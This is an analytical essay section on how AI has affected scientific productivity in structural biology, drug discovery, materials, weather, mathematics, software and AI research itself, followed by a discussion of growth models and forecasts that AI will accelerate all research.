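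Innovation Growth Lab reached similar conclusions from different data. It analysed 5 million papers, clinical articles, patents and structures, and compared AlphaFold with other advances in structural biology from the same years. Links to AlphaFold were associated with publication rates 2.5% higher for researchers and 5.1% higher for laboratories, about the same as for the other advances (Innovation Growth Lab, 2025). In a later article on the study, Innovation Growth Lab called the effect on patents, clinical articles and disease research "moderate and mixed", and suggested that five years might be too short to see a larger effect or that AlphaFold covers too small a part of drug discovery.

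DeepMind supported that study, though the lab worked as an independent assessor. Google DeepMind (2025) also reports that more than 200,000 papers used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. That figure is compatible with the 2.5%, because a tool can become standard across a field by making one task easier while the number of papers each scientist publishes hardly changes.

Yin, at Cornell, and colleagues tracked 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out. The change was concentrated in studies that cited AlphaFold and in proteins for which it gave confident predictions. So far, structural biology doesn't fit some researchers' worry that AI narrows science by drawing people to topics that already have plenty of data.

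New proteins do not necessarily lead to new ideas, however. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) traces the ideas in structural biology papers from 2010 to 2025 and concludes that AlphaFold probably generated new concepts only within a fairly small group of computational scientists. Elsewhere, AlphaFold mainly reopened questions that had nearly gone dormant because nobody could solve the structures.

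AlphaFold is another example of why joint papers are a poor measure of coupling. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) estimates how much AlphaFold increased collaboration between structural biologists and computer scientists. The effect shrank from 2022 to 2024, probably because tutorials and simpler tools let biologists work alone. A count of joint papers would therefore suggest that the two fields were drifting apart, even though biologists were relying more on software.

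### Drugs and materials

Besides predicting protein structures, AI can propose a drug's target, design the molecule and predict whether it will be toxic, and some of the resulting drugs have been tested in patients. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal lung disease, and to design a drug against it. It took about 18 months to get a molecule ready for safety studies. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Only 18 patients took that dose, so larger trials could easily give a different result.

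In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted how many AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in human trials. In the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, compared with a usual rate of 40–65%. In the second phase, which tests whether the drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs. Because the second-phase sample was only ten molecules, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

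If the pattern holds, AI is producing molecules with better drug-like properties without making it easier to predict which ones will work in patients. This is what we would expect from Scannell and Bosley's argument about poor tests. Counts of approved drugs cannot yet show AI's effect, because most drugs approved by 2025 began development before these tools existed.

The gap between prediction and product is larger in materials research. In 2023 DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many in the sample were small variations on known crystals, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

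A robotic laboratory at Berkeley was meant to help with the next step, making the materials. Its team reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. A group including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reviewed the X-ray data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. The software had probably mistaken known compounds for new ones because their atoms were mixed more randomly than its analysis allowed for. The lab could mix and heat powders quickly, but identifying the products still required an expert.

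In May 2025 MIT asked for the withdrawal of a paper that had seemed to follow AI's effects from new materials to product prototypes, saying it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, had posted the paper in November 2024. It covered 1,018 scientists at a large American company that had supposedly introduced an AI tool to randomly chosen teams, and reported 44% more new materials, 39% more patent filings and 17% more product prototypes.

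The numbers had looked believable partly because they were smaller at each later stage, as economists expected. Without them, there is no good measurement of AI's effect on materials research from discovery to product.

### Weather and mathematics

Weather forecasting is the clearest case where AI directly improved the final output. DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one machine, while a conventional forecast takes a supercomputer about an hour. It beat the leading European physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 measures. In February 2025 the European weather centre began running its own AI model alongside its physics-based one. The centre reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones.

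AI had several advantages in weather forecasting. Developers could train on about forty years of detailed records and check each forecast against the actual weather within days. They also used AI to change the slow step in forecasting, whereas in drug research AI sped up steps before the slow one.

AI weather models still depend on conventional ones. They are trained on records in which a physical model has filled the gaps between past observations, and each new forecast starts from an estimate of current weather that conventional software builds from satellite, balloon and weather station data. They are also limited in predicting rare extremes. Early AI models predicted hurricanes' paths much better than their strength, so developers have since trained models on historical storm records. People still have to act on the forecasts, and nobody has measured how much earlier or better they now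 do so.

In 2026 AI systems solved famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that people had worked on for decades. Because the proof is the final output in mathematics, AI has clearly affected the field. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that AI advanced first in coding and mathematics because developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest where a computer can check them.

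A new theorem doesn't speed up physics or engineering until somebody finds a use for it. That has always taken time, and mathematicians also have to understand a proof before they can build on it. So although mathematics provides strong evidence that AI can speed up a field, it doesn't yet provide much evidence about how fast the benefit spreads.

### Software

Software has the best data on how a large gain shrinks before it reaches a finished product, because programmers leave a record of every step. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined the public record with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool. Few developers worked without AI by 2026, so the study matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

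The table gives output after developers had adopted all the tools, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been:

| Stage | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

The headline comparison, 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, slightly overstates the gap because only the first figure includes the newest tools. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer and colleagues did not calculate an effect on releases for these tools, which work alone and by design cannot release software. The two older generations raised releases by 10% and 20%, or about 30% combined (1.10 × 1.20 = 1.32). They raised commits by 140%, which is still more than four times the increase in releases.

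Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to AI's output being a poor substitute for the human work that follows it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another, is 0.25. At zero, extra code is useless unless people also do more reviewing. In a simplified version of their model, where output depends equally on code and human checking, 2.8 times as much code with no extra checking raises output by 24% at an elasticity of 0.25, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. At an elasticity of 1, 2.8 times as much code would raise output by 67%.

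At 0.25, even a perfect coding tool soon stops helping, and further gains have to come from faster reviewing, testing and releasing. But the estimate describes past work and would rise if AI took over some of those steps.

More releases might also not mean more useful software. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release has not. A growing share of new apps find almost no users. The data don't show whether the extra apps are poor or people cannot find and try them quickly enough.

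The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which is a large part of the industry. It's also observational, so a developer may adopt a tool just as a busy period begins. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on non-AI tools, and found that the effects followed the release dates of major new models.

Randomised trials avoid the problem, but it is hard to run them quickly enough to keep up with new AI tools. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three company trials with 4,867 developers and found that an early coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26%, plus or minus about 20 percentage points. In a trial with tools from early 2025, experienced developers worked about 19% more slowly with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

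METR (2026), the nonprofit evaluator that ran this last trial, later tried to repeat it. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who took part were probably the ones AI helped least, so the estimated gain was likely too low. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and had trouble timing people who ran several AI agents at once. After talking with developers, METR thought AI was helping more than it had a year earlier, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase.

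### What AI gets from other fields

AI has benefited more from advances in chips than from any other field. The computing power available for AI still grows about threefold a year, according to METR researcher Kwa (2026). Chip density used to grow 35% a year, a rate at which tripling takes more than three and a half years. Most of the difference comes from companies buying more chips and from chips designed for AI.

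Money is therefore the strongest link back from AI to chips. AI companies' orders pay for new factories and designs, much as gun and sewing-machine makers paid for better machine tools. AI also helps with design directly, but the published gains are small. In 2025 DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up one of the calculations used to train its Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is a feedback loop, since an AI system sped up the making of AI systems, but the gain from one round can be small.

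AI depends on electricity much more than it helps to supply it. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected the amount to more than double by 2030. AI can help run the grid and cool the machines, but power lines and power stations take years to plan and build. An electricity shortage would slow AI down, and better software could do little to relieve it.

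Neuroscience still contributes little to AI. Since 2020, as in the 2010s, AI has helped neuroscience more than the reverse, and no measurement shows that this help has led to better AI.

### AI's effect on AI research

The most important feedback loop is in AI research itself, where better models help researchers make better models. Since 2025, people have been able to measure parts of this loop using AI companies' own data.

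Kwa started from one figure. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa used a standard economic formula:

Researcher output = (code output)^β

Here β is the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. If β is one half, eight times as much code produces √8, or about 2.83, times as much research. Kwa's final estimate was about 2.5, which allows for AI helping less with important code than with routine code.

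The eightfold figure is the weak point. Among the developers Demirer and colleagues studied, lines of code rose about 17-fold while releases rose 30%, so AI inflates code volume most. Kwa allows for this, noting that the estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 if AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same job.

The two analyses also disagree about how far one kind of work can replace another. Kwa argues that the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work must be at least 0.5. At 0.3, researchers would have to code over 100 times faster and spend under 4% of their time on it to produce eight times the code, which seems implausible. Demirer and colleagues' figure of 0.25 is lower still, but it covers a different pair of tasks, so both could be right. If Anthropic's research works like public software development, however, much of the extra code must be worth little.

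METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested research speed more directly in a small pilot experiment. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains an AI model, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot used a single task with a clear score, and it compared the two models only with each other, not with working without AI.

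Those results are about researchers. The next step in the loop is whether the models themselves improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to find out. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. Their main measure combines many tests of AI ability into one index. They compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

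| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Including the other developers lowers the estimate a good deal. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because the company tunes its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including more unreleased models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9.

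METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kwa gets nearly the same answer using a rule from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress depends on researchers' output raised to the power 0.55, with computing power supplying the rest. Under that rule, 2.5 times the research output gives 1.7 times the progress.

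The match is encouraging because one method starts from code and the other from test scores. But both use Anthropic's data, and each depends on a guessed number, the 80% in one and the 0.55 in the other.

Some of the acceleration may have come from progress getting easier. Epoch AI, a research group, found that several measures of AI ability began rising faster at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. Developers had found a productive new way to train models, by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar point, and adds that a doubling from more research labour is evidence against the strongest claims that computing power limits progress, though it does not rule out such a limit later.

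Outsiders cannot check the central finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

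These numbers matter in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is the plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report, believes the company has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's reviewers were more cautious in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

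Judgement is probably what limits AI research now. Newsroom America reports that, in METR's original analysis, the length of tasks models could complete, measured by how long people take, doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, although the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3.

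Those tasks mostly have checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers saw early signs of this.

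The evidence that this loop is closed and raises the rate of progress is moderate, but it is stronger than for any other loop between technologies since the 1960s. It comes mainly from one company, consists of scores on well-defined tests, and much of it is secret. It also covers only about a year, so the doubling could be a one-time step, like the one the two-field model predicts when a link forms, or the start of a longer acceleration.

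### Why the whole economy has hardly changed

National statistics do not yet show a jump in productivity. American output per hour has grown no faster in 2026 than in the previous two years, even as AI has spread through offices. Demirer and colleagues cite the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark about a similar mismatch between heavy spending on computers and weak productivity figures. American productivity growth sped up from 1995 to 2004, long after most large firms had bought computers.

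Part of the lag arises because even a large gain in a small part of the economy barely changes the national rate. To move that rate much, AI has to help in large industries such as health care, construction and retail, where most of the work is physical or harder to check by computer.

Companies also have to reorganise before they benefit from a new tool. They retrain staff, rewrite procedures and run old and new systems side by side. Statisticians count the hours this takes but mostly don't count the improved organisation as output, so measured productivity can fall at first even when the investment is good.

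National accounts mainly record what people pay for, so some gains never appear in them. AlphaFold's structures and most weather forecasts are free, so the accounts would miss much of their benefit unless it led to a new drug or prevented damage to property that still earns money. In the software study, people's use of new apps did not rise with the number on offer. This shows a delay unrelated to measurement, since extra software adds little to output until somebody has a reason to use it.

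## Growth models and the forecasts that AI will speed up all research

METR's evidence of acceleration covers only AI research. Before any of that evidence existed, people were already forecasting that AI would speed up research in nearly every field. These forecasts are today's counterparts of the NBIC claims. One large difference is that Roco and Bainbridge expected four fields to speed each other up, whereas today's forecasters expect mostly one-way coupling, with AI speeding up the rest.

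### Three forecasts and their conditions

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei forecast that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, so like Collins and Roco, he has a stake in the outcome.

The 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" arrives. Amodei defines this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, does anything a person can do at a computer better than the most capable people, and works alone for days or weeks. It runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and can direct laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to do. He thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he used the same definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

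People could argue about whether the forecast period has started. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which meets part of the definition. But METR found that when models designed tests of AI, the tests were not useful, so models are not yet better than the best people at everything. If the period starts in 2027, the forecast can be judged between 2032 and 2037.

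Amodei also lists specific results, and says that the list does not rest on any rigorous method. The list includes a possible cut of 95% or more in cancer deaths. He reasons that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, so human scientists alone would eliminate most cancer this century. But at 2% a year, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and would take 148 years to fall by 95%. The list also includes a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150, which would continue the twentieth century's rise from roughly 40 to 75. He acknowledges that the earlier rise came mostly from preventing early deaths and that slowing ageing would take different methods.

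In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) made a broader forecast, that technology in general will advance as much in ten years as one would expect by 2125 at the last century's pace. Their research group, Forethought, thinks this may begin before the end of the 2020s. According to the summary published with the paper, this pace should be expected once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even if computing power stops growing, algorithms improve more slowly and AI does not improve itself.

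On 24 November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science. The Department of Energy's announcement, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), sets a goal to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". The president's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) in the Federal Register, does not include this goal or define productivity, but it requires yearly reports on results, including "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies".

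Officials have since restated the target without saying how they will measure it. In June 2026 Darío Gil, who leads the mission, applied it to "America's trillion-dollar-a-year R&D engine", according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE expects Genesis Mission to double R&D productivity over next decade* (2026). That includes company research, which the Department of Energy does not run. In November the department's *FACT SHEET* (2026) counted 297 projects, 369 institutions and $2.5 billion in computing and AI tools from partners. These are all inputs, and the $2.5 billion equals 0.25% of the trillion dollars Gil cited.

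The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Science A New Golden Age* (July 2026) sets a vaguer test that will be very hard to score. It proposes that in ten years researchers should be able to say they are free to pursue vital questions that they could not pursue before.

The think tank IFP urged the department to choose fewer goals and attach numbers to them. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* points out that the Manhattan Project, to which the president's order compares the mission, had one goal, while Genesis had 26. It now has 33. At least one of the 26 did have numbers. It was to build nuclear reactors twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half, which is a component forecast that anyone could check.

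How hard the main target is to reach depends on how research productivity is measured. Doubling in ten years takes growth of 7.2% a year. Research productivity in chips, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, has been falling by about 7% a year, so it would halve by 2035 if that trend continued. For it to double, AI would have to raise it to four times the level on that trend. Fort and colleagues found that breakthrough patents per research dollar had tripled in about 45 years, which is growth of 2.5% a year. If that trend continued, this measure would rise 28% by 2035 without any added effect from AI.

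The money for Genesis could also have paid for other research. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil disputed accounts that his office had diverted research funds to the mission. If the office did divert funds, some of the gains in Genesis projects would come at the expense of other work.

### Engines, combinations and search

Several older ideas in economics support these forecasts. In 1995, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described general-purpose technologies, the category in which Roco placed nanotechnology. In their account, such a technology keeps improving as it spreads and prompts its users to invent things that go with it. Those inventions raise demand for a better version, which can lead to further improvements in the technology.

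History gives less support to the idea that these technologies accelerate growth. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electricity, engines, chips and the internet. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI might only do the same for a while longer. He considers this view pessimistic but possible.

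Martin Weitzman's 1998 model of recombinant growth comes closest to the mathematics of convergence. In the model, new ideas come from combining old ones. With n ideas there are n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, so 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs and 1,000 ideas make 499,500. Joining fields also adds pairs. Four separate fields with 100 ideas each have 19,800 pairs in total, and merging them into one field of 400 ideas raises that to 79,800, about four times as many. Because the number of pairs grows so much faster than the number of ideas, a forecaster who counts possible combinations will always expect explosive growth.

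But researchers have to test the combinations. Suppose they can test 5,000 pairs a year and one in a hundred works. Starting from 100 ideas, they test every pair in the first year and gain about 50 ideas, or 50% growth. From the second year on, there are more untested pairs than they can get through, so they keep gaining about 50 ideas a year. By the time they have 1,000 ideas, growth has dropped to 5%. In Weitzman's model, long-run growth depends on how much a society spends on testing, because there are always more combinations to test.

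Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl applied this to AI as a tool for searching the combinations. If AI picks pairs so well that five in a hundred work, the same 5,000 tests yield 250 ideas a year instead of 50. The gain depends on how well the predictions match laboratory results. GNoME predicted millions of crystals, but chemists found few useful ones in a sample. A one-off improvement in prediction raises the yearly number of ideas only once. For growth to keep accelerating, testing has to get faster too.

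### A twelve-year project

Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, 4 for discovery and 8 for everything after it. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the 4 years become 0.4 and the total falls to 8.4. The project is then 12 / 8.4 = 1.43 times as fast. Even instant discovery would make it only 1.5 times as fast.

Halving the total to 6 years would require cutting the later steps from 8 years to 5.6. Making the whole project ten times faster, Amodei's upper figure for biology, would require cutting them to 0.8 years.

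Speed per project is not the only thing that matters, because researchers can run many projects at once. Amodei relies on this. He thinks experiments have delays that no amount of intelligence can remove, but that "massive parallelism" is possible on top of them. So suppose discovery produces ten times as many candidate drugs from now on, and hospitals can test them all. Eight years' worth of older projects are already in development. The number of normal years' worth of drugs that arrive in the next ten years is then

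8 + 10 × (10 − delay)

where the delay is the time from discovery to approval.

| Delay after discovery | Normal years' worth of drugs in ten years |
|---|---|
| 8 years | 28 |
| 4 years | 68 |
| 1 year | 98 |

With today's delay, the tenfold gain in discovery gives much less than Amodei's 50 to 100 years, and all the extra drugs arrive in the final two years. With a one-year delay, which is roughly what Amodei expects for drugs that work very well, it reaches the top of his range. His forecast therefore depends at least as much on trials as on discovery. It also depends on trial capacity. If trials could handle only twice as many new drugs each year as they do now, even a one-year delay would give about 26 years' worth.

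### Why substitution decides the result

Amodei asks what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful, and calls the extra progress that more of it would bring the "marginal returns to intelligence". An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. He lists five things that can run short:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow at their own pace
- data, as in particle physics, where theorists cannot choose between theories without a bigger accelerator
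- complexity, because some systems are chaotic and nobody can predict them far ahead
- people, including laws on clinical trials and reluctance to change habits
- physical laws

He still expects a tenfold gain in biology, because a few discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of its progress. Most of these are tools such as gene editing, microscopes and DNA sequencing. He argues that the returns to intelligence are high here because the same few people often make several of these discoveries, and because many could have been made much earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

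Neither point is conclusive. Scientists who have made one discovery also get more money and better students, which helps them make the next. CRISPR's function became clear in 2005, when researchers found matches between bacterial and viral DNA in sequence databases, so the discovery had to wait for data as well as insight. Amodei also expects nearly everything else in medicine to follow from the tools. Sequencing is one of the tools he lists, and its price fell far faster than anyone forecast, but treatment did not improve to a similar degree.

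Suppose anyway that such discoveries account for half of progress and become ten times faster, while the other half continues at the same speed. If the two halves add together, progress is 5.5 times as fast. If every advance has to pass through both in turn, progress is only about 1.8 times as fast.

The elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, captures this difference. More exactly, it is the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is the elasticity and r = (σ − 1)/σ, the speed-up in this example is

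(½ × 10^r + ½)^(1/r)

| Elasticity | AI's half is 10 times faster | AI's half is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (the inputs are interchangeable) | 5.5 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

At 0.3, a tenfold improvement already gives nearly all the possible gain, and further progress in AI adds almost nothing until the other half improves. At 1 or above, the gains have no upper limit.

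Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They call tasks that everything else depends on "weak links". If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The table gives this factor for different shares:

| Share of the economy | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
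|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (work done at a computer) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The twelve-year project corresponds to a σ of 0.5 and a share of a third, so instant discovery makes it 1.5 times as fast.

Figures from this formula can mislead when people repeat them without the elasticity. For example, Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a calculation by Jones in which replacing half of the economy's inputs raises output by 19%. With an elasticity of 0.3, the formula gives a 35% gain for replacing half of the inputs and 19% for replacing a third. An elasticity of 0.2 would give 19% for half.

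### The growth models compared

The formula holds everything but AI fixed. In full growth models, extra output also funds more machines and research, and machines take over more tasks as they improve.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built an influential growth model in 2019. In their model, machines take over a growing share of tasks at a pace the modellers assume, and a machine never gets better at a task it already does. Bottlenecks can hold growth down for a long time, but growth can explode if AI takes over all the work of making goods and ideas. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review many models of this kind.

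Jones and Tonetti also model how machines improve at the tasks they do and how new ideas determine which tasks they take over next. Using American data, they find that most past growth came from handing tasks to machines that were improving much faster than people. If firms had gone on using machines only for the tasks they did in 1950, 87% of the growth in productivity from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened. In their model, automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. As in the simple two-field model, steady growth becomes impossible at a threshold, here when the strength of this loop reaches 1.

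They run the model forward with two settings. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, the loop's strength is 0.95. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than on the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, the strength is 2.06. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the model must break down by then.

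Other economists have made short-run estimates and models with more feedback. According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI might add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel replied that some of his inputs were too low and estimated 0.7 points. In Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model, AI's abilities depend on computing power, and investors spend more on chips as expected returns rise. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues studied how feedback in AI research and in other technologies might combine.

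| Model | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | AI takes over few tasks within ten years | Less than 1% more output after a decade |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Same approach, higher inputs | About 7% more after a decade |
| GATE, 2025 | More computing power means more automated tasks, and investment responds | Explosive growth possible |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025 | Several feedback loops reinforce each other | Explosive growth possible |
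| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern | σ = 0.3, machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | σ = 0.3, machines improve 9.5 points a year faster than people | Nearly 10% growth by 2040 |

Their results are sensitive to the details. In slides from May 2026, five weeks after the date on the paper, Jones put growth in the computer-industry case at 13% instead of about 10%. The case also starts from growth of more than 4% a year, about twice the actual American rate, so it assumes that growth has already sped up.

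The forecast of a century's progress in a decade looks modest or impossible depending on how easily tasks can substitute for one another. In Jones and Tonetti's equation for ideas, the growth rate of the stock of ideas is proportional to research effort divided by the cube of the stock, because ideas get harder to find. If the stock grows by 1% a year now, a century's progress in a decade requires growth of 10% a year. By the end of the decade, the stock would be 2.7 times as large, and keeping up that growth would take about 200 times today's research effort (10 × 2.7³).

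Forethought estimates that AI's cognitive labour grows more than twentyfold a year. At that rate, AI would go from doing as much research as people do to doing 200 times as much in less than two years. This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse can drop many of the favourable assumptions and keep the conclusion. But the conclusion depends on AI's effort being able to substitute for people, laboratories and time. If AI supplies half the inputs to research and the elasticity of substitution between AI and the other inputs is 0.5, even an infinite amount of AI only doubles effective research effort.

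Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to these bottlenecks. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones from the optimists' side, Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. This is more than twice Jones's fastest case, mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does.

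Jones argues in his 2026 working paper that weak links delay the large gains from AI but may bring its risks forward. The gains come later because AI has to take over the great majority of the weak links first. The risks may come sooner because someone who uses AI to break one link, for example by hacking the financial system, can do great damage at once.

### Can AI shorten the slow steps?

The bottleneck arithmetic assumes that the slow steps stay slow. Amodei replies that powerful AI would do everything biologists do, including designing experiments and inventing new ways to measure things, and not just analyse data as people imagine. He argues that over time it would find ways round the other limits. In the model's terms, this means the elasticity is higher in the long run than in the short run, or AI's share of the work keeps growing.

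Amodei applies this to clinical trials, the slowest step in medicine. Trials are large and slow partly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to tell a small benefit from chance. The number needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. Regulators also approve very effective drugs faster, and his example is the Covid-19 vaccines, which took nine months.

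This is a strong argument for some diseases. But the vaccines were tested during a pandemic, when enough people in the trials caught the disease within months, and governments had paid for factories in advance. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease has to last long enough to show whether people develop it, however well the drug works. Amodei accepts this for ageing, which takes decades, and says progress there may need reliable biological markers so researchers can see an effect early.

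Better laboratory tests would help more widely, because fewer weak drugs would reach trials. Amodei hopes that AI will produce cell models, animal models or simulations that predict what happens in people. Scannell and Bosley's analysis of drug tests supports putting effort into better predictive tests. So far there is little sign that this effort has worked, since AI-discovered drugs have passed the second phase of trials at about the usual rate.

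Sometimes people remove a slow step altogether, as firms did with postal delivery when they switched from letters to email. Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks and allows only new ways of doing them, such as tilling soil with a tractor instead of an ox. They report that letting people invent new products with new tasks would give many of the same predictions but make the model much more complicated. The model would probably show faster growth if it also let people eliminate tasks.

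Jones also gives counterexamples. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, since reading scans is only part of the job. Self-driving cars were still spreading slowly more than twenty years after the US government held a race for them in 2005. In both cases, the remaining tasks took much longer to automate than the impressive one.

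### Which numbers have people measured?

The growth models look equally precise throughout, but some of their inputs are official statistics and others are guesses. These are the main ones in Jones and Tonetti's model:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of income that goes to capital | 35% in 1950, 42% in 2023 | Official statistics |
| Share of tasks that machines do | 33% in 1950, 81% in 2023 | Estimates from ChatGPT's research tool |
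| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 or 9.5 points a year | Calculated from the rows above and productivity data |
| How fast people improve | 0.5% a year | Assumed |
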